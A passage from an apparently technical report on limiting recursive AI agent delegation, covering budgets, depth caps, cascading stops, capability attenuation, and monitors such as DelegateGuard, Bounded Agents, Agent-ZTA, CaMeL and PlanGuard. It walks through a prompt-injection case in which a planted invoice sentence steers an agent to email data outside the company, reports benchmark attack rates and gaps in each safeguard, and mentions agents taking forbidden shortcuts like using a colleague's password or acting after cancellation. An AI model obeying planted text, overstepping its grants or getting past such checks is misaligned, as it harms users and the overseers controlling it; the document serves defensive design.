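A developer can limit the size of the tree by capping the total number of subagents. Capping only the number running at once mostly slows the work down. If 780 subagents each take a minute and 20 can run at once, the work takes about 39 minutes, and the user still pays for all 780.

A limit on simultaneous agents can cause deadlock when parent agents wait for their subagents. Suppose 20 subagents fill every available place and each needs a subagent of its own. If the software queues their requests and waiting parents keep their places, none can ever continue. Refusing the requests avoids this deadlock because each parent can do the work itself.

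Either kind of cap can leave work undone, and the parent has to find out about it. Suppose the supplier agent may start eight subagents but has eleven invoices to read. A total based on eight invoices looks just like a total based on eleven. The systems below report unfinished work in different ways:

| System | Event | What the parent or user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Too many subagents are already running | An error that tells the model not to retry |
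| Claude Code | A subagent reaches its limit on turns | Its output so far, marked as partial |
| Codex batch jobs, as of June 2026 | A worker exits without reporting a result | An error in that item's row of the results file |
| *LCM* | An item keeps failing after several attempts | A failed status for that item |

Recording a separate status for each item is the safest of these. The software in *LCM* marks every item in a batch as pending, running, completed or failed. For the supplier report, a program could then check the statuses, find eight invoices completed and three pending, and hold back the total. If the parent receives only a paragraph from each subagent, it has to detect that three are missing.

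The parent agent also needs to handle partial output carefully. Anthropic lets the parent resume a subagent that ran out of turns, so stopping a subagent does not have to waste its work. But if the parent summarizes a partial result, the summary may drop the label marking it as partial, just as it may drop the record of where a planted request came from.

Another weakness of a simple cap on the total is that requests count against it in the order they arrive. One branch that starts many subagents to search old emails could reach the cap before the agent has reconciled any amounts.

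### A budget the whole tree shares

A shared budget solves this by dividing a fixed amount among the branches. Let *B* be a parent's budget, *s* the amount it has already spent, and *r* a reserve for finishing its own work. If it gives its children budgets *b₁* to *bₖ*, then

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ ≤ B − s − r.

Even without the reserve, the children's budgets must sum to no more than the parent's remaining budget, B − s. Because this limit applies to every parent, the whole tree can never spend more than the root's original budget, whatever its depth or branching factor.

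Suppose the user allows one million tokens for the supplier report:

| Step | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Root budget | 1,000,000 |
| Already spent on planning | 100,000 |
| Reserved for reconciling, drafting and sending | 300,000 |
| Given to the subagent that gathers invoices | 600,000 |
| Spent by that subagent on searching | 50,000 |
| Given to eleven invoice readers, at 40,000 each | 440,000 |
| Left for web portals and other surprises | 110,000 |

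If each subagent instead received a copy of its parent's full budget, the rule would fail. In a tree with a branching factor of 5 and a depth of 3, all 156 agents could use a million tokens each.

The software has to subtract a child's budget from the available tokens as soon as the parent assigns it. Otherwise, if two requests for 80,000 tokens are made at the same moment when 110,000 are available, the software could approve both. When a child finishes early, the software can return the child's unused tokens.

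A shared token budget can also guarantee termination without a separate depth cap. If starting an agent deducts at least 5,000 tokens, a budget of one million supports at most 200 agents, even in a single chain, although a chain that long would rarely be useful.

Not every limit should be divided like this. Subagents working in parallel can all have the same deadline, and they can also have some of the same permissions. Sharma and Shah (2026) propose in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* that a delegated permission scope must not exceed the parent's. Two subagents can both hold the parent's full permission to read the mailbox, but their combined spending must stay within its budget.

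Deciding how much each child agent needs is difficult because the parent has to set budgets before seeing the work. In a batch of invoices, for example, one may run to 80 pages. According to Anthropic, subagents' requests in Claude Code count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation. The branches therefore share a limit, and one branch can use all of it unless each has a separate allowance.

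### Requiring each delegation to shrink the task

An agent can waste its whole budget by giving its task to a subagent that gives the same task to another. *LCM* describes Lossless Context Management, a system that guards against this with a rule called the scope-reduction invariant. Whenever a subagent asks to start another, it must declare which work it is handing over and which it is keeping. If it cannot name any work it is keeping, the software rejects the request and tells it to do the work directly.

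Suppose a subagent's assignment is to get two invoices from two supplier portals:

| Work handed over | Work kept | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Get both invoices | None | The software rejects the request |
| Get the invoice from the first portal | Get the invoice from the second portal | The software accepts a real reduction |
| Get both invoices | Check the result | The software may accept it, though the task has not shrunk |

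The last case shows why a declaration in ordinary language does not guarantee progress. The next subagent, and every subagent after it, could also hand over both invoices and keep "check the result". Each would declare some work it had kept without ever opening a portal.

A real guarantee needs a measure of the remaining work, written here as μ. Suppose μ is always a whole number, never falls below zero, and satisfies

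μ(child's task) < μ(parent's task)

at every delegation. A chain that starts with μ = 11 can then contain at most 11 delegations. For reading invoices, μ could be the number of unread invoices, which software can count. There is no obvious count for "draft a clear report".

Even a correct measure guarantees only that the chain ends, not that it is short. If an agent keeps one invoice and passes the other ten to a subagent, and each subagent also keeps one and passes on the rest, the result is ten levels of delegation where one would have been enough. The rule can also hinder legitimate work, because tasks sometimes grow for good reasons. The supplier agent, for example, had more work left after it started because only then did it discover the web portals.

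The rule in *LCM* does not apply to the main agent, to read-only exploration agents that cannot start subagents, or to requests for several parallel subagents. The paper argues that dividing work among siblings does not create a nested chain. But if those siblings can also make parallel requests, each could start two more subagents and give both its whole task, without having to state what work it was keeping.

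*LCM* nevertheless concludes that its rule makes a depth cap unnecessary, and reports no excessive or runaway delegation in its tests. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The tests used only the question-counting benchmark OOLONG, which the system handled mainly by sending each item to a separate model call with no tools. Those calls cannot delegate, so there may have been few delegations for the rule to limit.

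A second tool in the same system gives each item in a list to a full subagent, which can use the tool again. For example, a subagent assigned to a code repository could start others for the files inside it. *LCM* reports no endless recursion here either, and suggests this is because each level works on a smaller unit. For tasks like these, software could check whether the units get smaller by comparing the lists, without relying on the model's description.

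The declaration still seems worth requiring. It adds only a sentence or two and should catch the simplest failure, in which an agent passes on its own assignment unchanged, but it is a weak reason to remove the depth cap.

| Limit | Does it stop an endless chain? | Does it limit total cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Depth cap | Yes | Only with limits on branching and on each agent's spending |
| Cap on agents running at once | Not if parents finish before their children | No |
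| Cap on total subagents | Yes | Only with a limit on each agent's spending |
| Shared budget | Yes, if every agent has a minimum cost | Yes |
| Declared reduction in the task | Only if the reduction is real and measurable | No |

### Settings in Claude Code and Codex

Coding agents mostly rely on caps on depth and on the number of agents running at once. The settings changed during 2026, particularly for Codex:

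| Product | Levels below the main agent | Subagents at once | Total subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 by default | 20 by default | No limit |
| Codex, June 2026 | 1 by default | 6 by default | No general limit listed |
| Codex, September 2026 | No setting listed | Codex chooses unless the user sets a number | No limit listed |
| OpenAI's multi-agent API, November 2026 | No fixed limit | 3 by default | No fixed limit |

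In June, OpenAI advised users to keep Codex's default depth unless they needed recursive delegation. It warned that a higher value could turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of new subagents, and that limiting simultaneous threads would not remove the added cost and unpredictability. OpenAI's September documentation replaces the thread setting with a new one and no longer lists a depth setting. Users can therefore no longer look up or change the depth cap there, though Codex may still limit depth.

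In June, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. By September, according to OpenAI, instructions in a project's AGENTS.md file or in a skill (a reusable package of instructions) could also call for delegation. A stranger who can edit those files may be able to influence how many subagents Codex starts.

The multi-agent API lets developers build recursive agents into their own software. For most work, OpenAI recommends the default limit of three active subagents, counted across all levels of the tree. This strictly limits parallel work, but a long run could still create hundreds of subagents, a few at a time.

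Claude Code's limit of 20 simultaneous subagents also has exceptions. Anthropic does not enforce it in sessions using ultracode mode. A resumed subagent counts toward the limit, but Claude Code does not check the limit before resuming it, so a session can exceed 20. The depth cap is more strictly enforced. A fork at the depth limit still has the tool for starting subagents in its list, but the tool returns an error.

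OpenClaw does not let users raise its default depth limit of five levels. It also limits the number of children per agent. With five children each, a tree of that depth could contain 3,906 agents, including the main one, though a separate global limit prevents them from all running at the same time.

### Stopping a parent and its descendants

When a user stops an agent or the agent runs out of budget, the software must also stop all the subagents beneath it, or they will keep running.

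A reliable stop has four steps:

1. The software blocks new subagents anywhere in the branch.
2. It interrupts every agent in the branch, along with any programs those agents left running.
3. It waits until all of them have ended.
4. It records which actions they had already completed.

The software has to take the first step before it lists the subagents and starts ending them, because otherwise one could launch another that isn't on the list. The last step matters because stopping the subagents cannot recall an email, so the user needs to know whether the report went out before the stop arrived.

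To find all of an agent's descendants, the software needs a record of which agent started which. OpenAI's multi-agent API records this in each agent's name. For example, a subagent called "/root/reviewer" might start "/root/reviewer/tester", so software can identify the whole branch by finding the names that begin with "/root/reviewer". The API also has an interrupt action, which OpenAI describes as interrupting one agent's active turn without deleting its context. A developer should therefore check that it also interrupts the agent's descendants before relying on it to stop a branch.

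An interruption may also be temporary. In the same API, another agent can assign more work to an interrupted agent and start it again. According to Anthropic, the model in Claude Code can restart a subagent it stopped by sending it a message. If the user stopped the subagent, Claude Code refuses the message and tells the model that the agent was cancelled. This doesn't prevent the model from giving the same work to a new subagent.

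Background work needs particular attention because it can outlast the subagent that started it. In Claude Code's interactive terminal, a subagent normally waits for the subagents it started. When developers run Claude Code from their own programs and turn off fork mode, a nested subagent can outlast its parent and report to the main conversation instead. Shell commands that a subagent starts in the background can also continue after the subagent's turn ends.

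According to OpenAI, Codex has a panel in code editors that lets the user stop all running subagents. The sidebar in the web version of ChatGPT Work, a related product, shows subagents' activity but has no control for stopping an individual subagent. OpenClaw's listed features for nested agents include a "cascade stop".

All these methods work only on an agent's descendants. In the Hugging Face attack, stopping PHASEONE[big] and its descendants would not have stopped the agents it had recruited by message. In such a case, the operator has to stop every agent that accepted work from the original agent, or simply every agent in the run.

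### A harmful subgoal at depth 1

Size limits do reduce the number of chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each self-generated subgoal independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. With a branching factor of 5, the chance that a tree contains at least one harmful subgoal rises quickly with depth:

| Depth | Self-generated subgoals | Chance of at least one harmful subgoal |
|---|---|---|
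| 1 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 30 | 3% |
| 3 | 155 | 14% |
| 4 | 780 | 54% |

An attacker can succeed with a small tree of subgoals. In the supplier example, the planted requirement expands "send the report" to include an outside address. That subgoal sits at depth 1, needs at most one subagent, costs only slightly more than sending the report to the finance team alone, and is a genuine reduction of the root goal. It passes all the limits described here, and any cap strict enough to block it would also stop the agent from sending the report to the finance team.

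A budget would also fail to stop an attack that lowers spending, such as the altered worker description that steered the planner away from web searches.

Limits can also put pressure on agents to break rules. Like the blocked agents that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested, an agent running out of tokens might take a forbidden shortcut, such as using a colleague's password because it is quicker than requesting a login. No test described here measured that effect directly. Giving agents an approved way to report being stuck reduced shortcuts in the blocked-agent tests, and would be a simple precaution here too. An agent approaching a size limit could then return eight invoices and the names of the three suppliers it did not reach.

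## Limiting the authority a subgoal carries

Another safeguard is to give each subgoal only the permissions it needs, whereas size limits restrict only the number of subgoals. If the subagent that reads invoices cannot send email, a request planted in an invoice to send a message fails even when the model tries to follow it.

### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem got its name from an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that let users name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. That directory also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

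The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to that file. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters", and it could not indicate whose authority it was using for a particular write. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits its holder to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

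A subagent that inherits all its parent's permissions is in the compiler's position:

| | Compiler | Subagent reading invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Its job | Translate a program | Extract the amounts |
| Authority the job doesn't need | Writing to the billing file | Sending email for the company |
| Who misdirects it | A user who names the billing file | A stranger who names an outside address |
| What the system checks | Whether the compiler may write there | Whether the subagent may send email |

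Because a language model may treat any sentence in an invoice as an instruction, the subagent is also easier to misdirect than the compiler, which treated a file name only as a file name.

### Attenuation and its proof

Attenuation is the rule that authority may shrink but never grow when an agent delegates it. Let A₀ be the set of actions the user permits, and let Aₖ be the set that an agent at depth k may take. The rule is

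Aₖ₊₁ ⊆ Aₖ.

By induction, no agent at any depth has more authority than the user granted. This is true by definition at depth 0. Suppose it is true at depth k, so Aₖ ⊆ A₀. The software starts an agent at depth k + 1 only if Aₖ₊₁ ⊆ Aₖ, so Aₖ₊₁ ⊆ A₀. If the software also checks each action against the acting agent's set before executing it, no agent in the tree can take an action outside A₀.

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, prove the same result for grants that contain more than a list of actions. A grant γ has permitted effects C, obligations O such as getting a manager's approval, constraints X on which sources may settle open details, and validity conditions Δ such as an expiry time. A delegated grant γ′ is acceptable if

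C′ ⊆ C, O ⊆ O′, X ⊆ X′ and Δ′ ⇒ Δ.

Permitted effects cannot expand, obligations and constraints can be added but not removed, and the new validity conditions must be at least as strict as the old ones.

Both proofs hold only if software outside the model makes the checks, every action passes through that software, and no agent can forge a grant. A prompt that tells a subagent not to send email doesn't meet these conditions, because planted text can cause the model to ignore the prompt.

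The rule also allows Aₖ₊₁ to equal Aₖ, so each parent can pass on all of its authority and still comply. Attenuation therefore prevents authority from growing but does not ensure that it shrinks.

The proof does not cover authority from outside the chain either. If the supplier agent finds a colleague's password in an old email, the web portal will accept it without checking any grant. To prevent this, the software must also control which websites the agent can reach.

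### Permissions for the supplier report

A set of narrow grants for the supplier report might look like this. Every subagent may also return its result to its parent.

| Holder | May read | May send |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Supplier emails from March and their attachments | One report to the finance team |
| Searching subagent | Supplier emails from March | Nothing |
| Extracting subagent | The invoices assigned to it | Nothing |
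| Sending subagent | The finished report | One report to the finance team |

The planted request for an extra copy can still reach the planner through the extracting subagent's summary, and the planner may add the outside address to "send the report". But when the planner requests permission for a subagent to write to that address, the software checks the main agent's grant and refuses because the grant doesn't include it. The main agent can't send the copy itself either. The check works even after summaries have erased the request's origin, because it doesn't depend on who suggested the action.

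A grant of authority to send email has to specify recipients, because permission to use the email tool would cover any address. Wei and Xiong therefore define authority by the effects it permits, such as disclosing a particular summary to a particular person. In their example, a user wants an expense summary sent to a manager, and a receipt contains a request to copy in someone else. The mail gateway blocks this because the grant covers only the manager.

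The protection also depends on the root grant. If the user lets the main agent email anyone, the outside address is already in A₀, and the planner can pass that permission down without breaking the rule. The grants in the table also don't prevent a supplier from stating a false amount, which the sending subagent would be permitted to deliver to finance.

### How a credential carries the limits

A subagent needs a way to prove to a mail server or file store what it is allowed to do. One option is OAuth, a widely used standard in which a program presents a token as proof of permission. In OAuth token exchange, an agent asks a central server for a token with fewer permissions to give to its subagent. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), this keeps policy in one place and makes permissions easier to revoke, but adds a delay.

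Exchanged tokens can record the whole chain of agents and restrict who may act for whom. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that recording the chain does not reduce the authority passed along it. The token-exchange standard doesn't define how much authority each step should remove, so the developer has to add that rule.

Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the holder narrow a token without contacting a server. They use a function called HMAC, which combines a key and a text into a short code that nobody can produce without the key. The service that issues the token keeps a secret key K and computes

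s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier).

To add a restriction c₁, such as "attachment 7 only", the holder computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁). It passes on the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. The recipient can add another restriction in the same way, using s₁ as the key, but cannot remove c₁, because that would require s₀. When someone presents the token, the service recomputes the chain from K and checks every restriction. Biscuits, a newer format, use public-key signatures, so other services can verify a token without the issuer's secret.

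These formats let a parent narrow a token but don't require it to. If planted text leads the parent to pass on its token unchanged, the token will still pass the cryptographic checks. Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that some systems have a model choose the permissions and rely on cryptography to stop later expansion. It would be safer for ordinary software to add the restrictions from a fixed template for each type of subagent.

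Credentials also help only where services require them. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 reachable servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. About 41% required no authentication, and all 119 servers tested that used OAuth had at least one flaw in their implementation of it.

### DelegateGuard narrows purpose and depth

In October 2026 Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues published *DelegateGuard*, a monitor that checks every data-moving action outside the model. Each grant is a list of seven items:

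G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩.

They are the holder, the purpose, the labels of the data it may handle, the permitted operations, the permitted destinations, the remaining delegation depth, and whether someone has revoked the grant. For the sending subagent, the grant could be

⟨sending subagent, supplier-report/send, {March report}, {transmit}, {finance team}, 0, not revoked⟩.

A child grant's purpose must fall within its parent's, and its labels, operations and destinations must be subsets of the parent's. Its remaining depth must also be smaller, and the holder of a grant with depth 0 cannot delegate. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, call this depth-bounded delegation. Unlike a depth cap on the whole tree, the limit can differ between grants, so a system could allow two levels of delegation for the right to read invoices and none for the right to send email.

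The benchmark for *DelegateGuard* combined five office workflows, three places to plant text and three kinds of attack: sending data outside, enlarging a grant, and acting after revocation. Each of the 45 combinations had a matching legitimate task. Two small open models attempted the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and the monitor blocked every attempt. Because each action broke one of the monitor's written rules, blocking was guaranteed, so the result is better evidence of how readily these models obey planted text than of how well the monitor works.

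A larger test ran whole workflows, 450 runs in all, and compared the monitor with other safeguards:

| Safeguard | Attacks that leaked data | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Rules on where labelled data may go | 20% | 100% |
| Blocking any output that contains the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

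By this measure, DelegateGuard did no better than a fixed list. The remaining 20% all came from code review, one of the five workflows, where the agent legitimately posts a public comment and an attacker can make it include the secret. The figure therefore depends on how many of the benchmark's workflows end with a public action. In a test with three other workflows of this kind, 36 of 84 attacks leaked data.

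In ten other cases, the monitor, DelegateGuard, blocked actions that the fixed list permitted. In five of these, a subagent tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to an allowed destination. Each check took one or two microseconds, not counting the rest of the agent's work.

Tran-Truong and colleagues also tested mistakes in the root grant. When they added one outside destination to it for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor was working as designed.

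### Bounded Agents adds six ceilings

*Bounded Agents*, which Muruaga published in August 2026, also narrows the permitted resources, actions and types of data at each delegation. In addition, it gives the chain six ceilings that can only fall from parent to child. Here is how someone might set them for the supplier report:

| Ceiling | Possible setting |
|---|---|
| Delegation depth | Two levels of subagents |
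| Total potential damage ("blast radius") | Low, with no access to payment systems |
| Irreversible effects | One sent email |
| Sensitivity of data | Invoices, but no personnel files |
| Combining different domains | Email and files, but not banking |
| Computing cost | A fixed budget for the whole task |

Whatever part of the damage allowance a parent has already used also counts against its child, so delegating never resets the count. Other checks compare each action with the declared task and require approval for high-impact actions.

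Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the run after the agent's first legitimate call, so that the test of the system did not rely on a model's resistance to attack. The test covered 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. A separate test applied the rules to 1,054 prepared cases from InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark.

| Benchmark | Attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
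|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Sending out data or money | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulation, such as false calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

Direct harm remained common because the system checks the type of action and the resource but not every detail of the call, so a single permitted action can be harmful if its details are wrong.

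The safeguards also prevented some legitimate work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 AgentDojo pairs, task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved them. Under the stricter setting, completion fell most on banking tasks, from 68.8% to 50%. A check typically took 0.05 milliseconds on an idle laptop processor, and 99% of checks took less than about 0.25 milliseconds.

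DelegateGuard lost no legitimate tasks in workflows that each had one legitimate destination and a grant written to fit. AgentDojo's tasks are more varied, so this result doesn't show that DelegateGuard would lose fewer legitimate tasks than the system tested on AgentDojo.

The AgentDojo results also provide little evidence about delegation, because each task runs a single agent. Muruaga tested chains of two to eight steps separately in 99 scripted scenarios, all of which came out as expected. Progent, which controls a single agent's tool calls, also reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 0% and kept task completion within two points of *Bounded Agents*. The benchmark results thus support checking actions outside the model, but they can't show what narrowing authority along a chain adds.

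### When permitted actions combine

An agent may be allowed to read confidential invoices and to send email, but not to email the invoices to a stranger. Giving the two permissions to different subagents doesn't fully separate them, because the planner passes text from one subagent to the other.

*Bounded Agents* describes software that keeps a single record of the types of action all agents take during a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. If every forbidden result requires both actions in a forbidden pair, no such result can occur, because the software refuses whichever action comes second.

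This argument holds only if the list of forbidden pairs is complete. When Muruaga removed one pair, the rate of successful data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. The software must also check actions one at a time, or two subagents could each get approval before the record shows what the other did. Some attacks avoid forbidden pairs by adding an intermediate step, such as copying data to a file before sending it, so the system can also forbid longer sequences. An attack that read data in one session and sent it in another still succeeded, because the record covers only one session.

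Banning pairs of actions is also too coarse for the supplier report, which requires both reading and sending, so the policy has to distinguish internal from external email. If the report had to go to an outside auditor, the declared task could lift the ban on combining reading with external email for that session. Only the limits on recipients would then stop the agent from sending the data to anyone else.

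Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that secrets can leak even when limits on recipients are perfect. A check that ignores a message's content must treat a harmless message and one containing a secret alike if they are otherwise identical, so the secret can get out through a permitted destination that an outsider can read. Suppose the supplier agent may email a supplier about a missing invoice. Text planted by that supplier could lead the agent to include a competitor's prices, and both the operation and the recipient would be permitted. Labels on the price data might expose the leak, but in the *DelegateGuard* tests a compromised agent could declare that its message contained no labelled data.

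### Purposes have no natural order

Software can easily check whether one set of files is part of another. Purposes are harder to check because someone has to decide which purposes fall within others. DelegateGuard compares the text of their labels. It treats "supplier-report/send" as within "supplier-report" because the first label begins with the second, followed by a slash. This comparison is exact, but an agent can attach the label "supplier-report/send" to any action.

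In tests, attacks that exploited purpose labels failed because the limits on data and destinations still applied, so these results don't show that the purpose field adds protection of its own. A root grant with too broad a purpose caused the monitor to block all 45 legitimate tasks, although a broader purpose should permit more. The broader label probably didn't match the start of those tasks' labels.

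Ibrahim and Li acknowledge that attenuating scope requires an ordering, and that the right ordering depends on the field. They rely mainly on resource limits, where an ordering already exists because, for example, a folder sits inside a workspace. No such ordering determines whether "compare prices across suppliers" is part of "prepare the supplier report". One company might consider the comparison routine and another might consider it a misuse of confidential data, so judging whether a subgoal serves the request requires a separate check.

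### When a subgoal needs more authority than its parent has

The supplier agent has permission to use the mailbox, but two invoices turn out to be on web portals. Under attenuation, no agent in the tree can authorise a visit to the portals, because none has that permission itself. Zhou and Zhang describe this as a basic difficulty of controlling agents, whose plans are often incomplete when the user grants authority.

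Wei and Xiong propose that the planner first look for another plan within its existing grant, such as asking the suppliers to email their invoices. If no such plan works, it should ask the user to add a specific permission. The new permission is then added at the root, and the software narrows it as it passes down to subgoals, as with any other permission.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) formalises the choice with a "delegation envelope". The agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it. When software can only estimate whether an action is permitted, more severe actions require a higher probability of being permitted. As an invented example, reading one more email might require 80% confidence and sending a payment 99.9%.

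Under *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, a subagent's request for review always goes to the human. A parent agent cannot approve it, which prevents a misled planner from approving the subgoals it has just written.

The human can also be misled. A request to "send the supplier its required copy" sounds routine unless the human can see that the requirement came from the supplier's own invoice. South warns that people who receive too many requests begin to approve them by reflex. Granting the agent more authority at the start reduces the number of requests but gives an attacker more to exploit.

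If the user refuses, the agent needs an approved way to report that it is stuck, just as it does when it nears a size limit.

### Late revocation and Agent-ZTA

Suppose the user cancels the report while the sending subagent is waiting to run. DelegateGuard checks the subagent's grant and every grant above it before each action, so revoking the main agent's grant blocks the email. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends checking authority at every privileged action, especially after delays and retries, rather than only once at the start.

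Cancellation is harder with Macaroons and Biscuits, because a service that accepts such a token may never receive notice of it. South calls revocation along these chains largely unsolved. Systems can send one another security alerts in near real time. An issuer can also limit how many times a token can be used, so that a token permitting one email limits the damage even if the alert arrives late.

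Revocation also requires someone to decide that a grant should end. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, a design from November, address the period in which every grant is still valid but an agent in the chain may be compromised. They distinguish D, the authority an agent received, from E(t), the part it may use at time t:

E(t) = D ∩ C(t) ∩ K(t).

C(t) is what the current mode of that branch of work allows. The mode can be normal, restricted, or "jail", in which the branch might be able to read approved diagnostic files but not write or delegate. K(t) is what policy allows, given the reported condition of the agent and of the relevant agents above it. Since E(t) is always part of D, a change in conditions can suspend or restore authority but never add to the original grant.

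A problem detected in one agent can lead to restrictions on the agents it delegated to or on the agent that delegated to it. If a monitor finds that the planner has been compromised, its subagents can lose permission to write even though their own credentials are still valid. If the monitor detects the planted sentence only after the extracting subagent has returned its summary, revoking that subagent's grant would achieve nothing, because its work is done. Agent-ZTA can instead restrict the planner's work that depends on the summary, including "send the report", while the planner continues with unrelated tasks.

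The software refuses an action if a required security report is missing or out of date. This is cautious, but a slow monitor could hold up legitimate work, and an attacker who could trigger false alarms might stop the supplier report.

Khan and Syed support the design with proofs and worked cases, but no experiments. They do not guarantee that news of a problem will reach every checkpoint at once, or that the software can interrupt an action already in progress. The design also relies on a separate system to detect the compromise. If no monitor detects the planted sentence, E(t) never changes, and only the original grant can stop the agent from reaching the outside address.

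## Checking subgoals against the original request

Suppose the company lets the supplier agent email outside addresses because it sometimes has to ask suppliers for missing paperwork. The agent reads two supplier messages. One contains the invoice with the planted requirement to send a copy of the finished report to an outside address. The other says the March invoice is attached, but it isn't. The agent may add a subgoal to send the copy after reading the first message, and another to ask for the missing invoice after reading the second. Both subgoals come from a stranger's email and involve writing to someone outside the company, which the agent has permission to do, but the user would want only the second.

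If the agent fixes its plan before reading either message, neither can change the plan. The agent then ignores the planted request, but it also never asks for the invoice. An agent that revises its plan as it reads can ask for the invoice, which is why recursive planning is useful, but it can also be tricked into sending the copy. Designers have tried several ways to let the agent ask for the invoice while preventing it from sending the copy.

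### Fixing the steps in advance

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to secure design, recommends plan-then-execute, in which the agent writes its entire plan before any tool returns untrusted text and never revises it. If the plan for the supplier report has six steps, ending with an email to the finance team, a sentence planted in a tool's output cannot add a seventh step.

Injected text can still affect the six existing steps. As *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, it can change the inputs to tool calls even when the calls themselves are fixed. If a model fills in the recipient only when it reaches the last step, it could take the address from the invoice it has just read. The planner can prevent this by writing the finance team's address into the plan at the start, but it can't do the same for the amounts because only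 the invoices contain them.

Fixed plans also fail when nobody is attacking. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to fetch sales figures from a billing service whose old web address no longer works. A useful agent would look up the new address, but one with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed call.

A planner can prepare for some surprises by writing branches, such as "If a supplier on the company's list has sent no invoice, ask for one," which would deal with the missing attachment. But Xiang and colleagues argue that nobody can list every possible problem in advance, and that an attacker who controls the condition can choose the branch. A needless reminder does little harm, but a branch that updates a supplier's bank details whenever an email announces new ones would be dangerous, even though the planner wrote it before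 reading anything.

### CaMeL: a program written from the request

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns the fixed plan into a program and also tracks the data that passes through it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes how it works:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
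3. A quarantined model with no tools extracts values from untrusted text, such as the amount in an invoice.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

The tags deal with part of the problem that plan-then-execute leaves unsolved. If planted text changes a recipient's address, the tag shows that the address came from an email, and the policy can block its use.

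*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reports much less favourable results from testing CaMeL on AgentDojo and a new benchmark, ReplanInject. In 43 of ReplanInject's 45 tasks, the agent has to read untrusted text to know what to do, and the attack is inside that text. The table gives the results with GPT-4.1.

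| Benchmark | Measure | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tasks completed, no attack | 82.5% | 42.3% |
| AgentDojo | Tasks completed under attack | 56.9% | 46.4% |
| AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | 34.1% | 0% |
| ReplanInject | Tasks completed, no attack | About 86% | 7.4% |
| ReplanInject | Tasks completed under attack | 20.2% | 9.8% |
| ReplanInject | Attacks that succeeded | 68.1% | 0% |

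CaMeL completed 116 of its 1,215 ReplanInject runs with this model. In 574 runs, the policy denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

These numbers come from a competitor that built the benchmark around tasks a fixed plan can't handle and used policies written for AgentDojo, so they don't predict how CaMeL would perform on ordinary tasks. AgentDojo has the opposite bias, since by Xiang and colleagues' count only 6 of its 97 tasks need a change of plan or policy. Even there, CaMeL roughly halved the number of tasks completed when there was no attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL reduced its completion rate from 86.6% to 46.4% without preventing any additional attacks.

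Xiang and colleagues show that CaMeL's payment policy can block legitimate payments and allow manipulated ones. The policy requires the recipient to come from the user, so it blocks "pay the bill from this sender" when the account number is in the bill. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers from a certain shop, the policy accepts Joe as the recipient but doesn't check the amount. The agent may then look up the price online, where planted text can inflate it.

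In the supplier example, CaMeL's program contains no call that sends a copy outside the company, so the planted request fails. The request for the missing invoice also fails unless the privileged model wrote a branch for it. Even then, the program would probably have to take the supplier's address from the company's own records, because a policy like the one for payments would reject an address taken from the email.

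### PlanGuard: comparing actions with a clean plan

Another approach lets the agent plan freely but compares each action with a plan that no outsider could have influenced. In *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026), an isolated planner receives only the user's instruction and the list of tools, and writes a set of reference actions. The software then intercepts every tool call the agent makes. It allows exact matches and blocks calls to any tool that isn't in the reference set. If the tool is in the set but the details of the call differ, a second model decides whether the difference is harmless.

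The supplier agent's actions would fall out as follows, if the isolated planner expected all the invoices to be in the mailbox:

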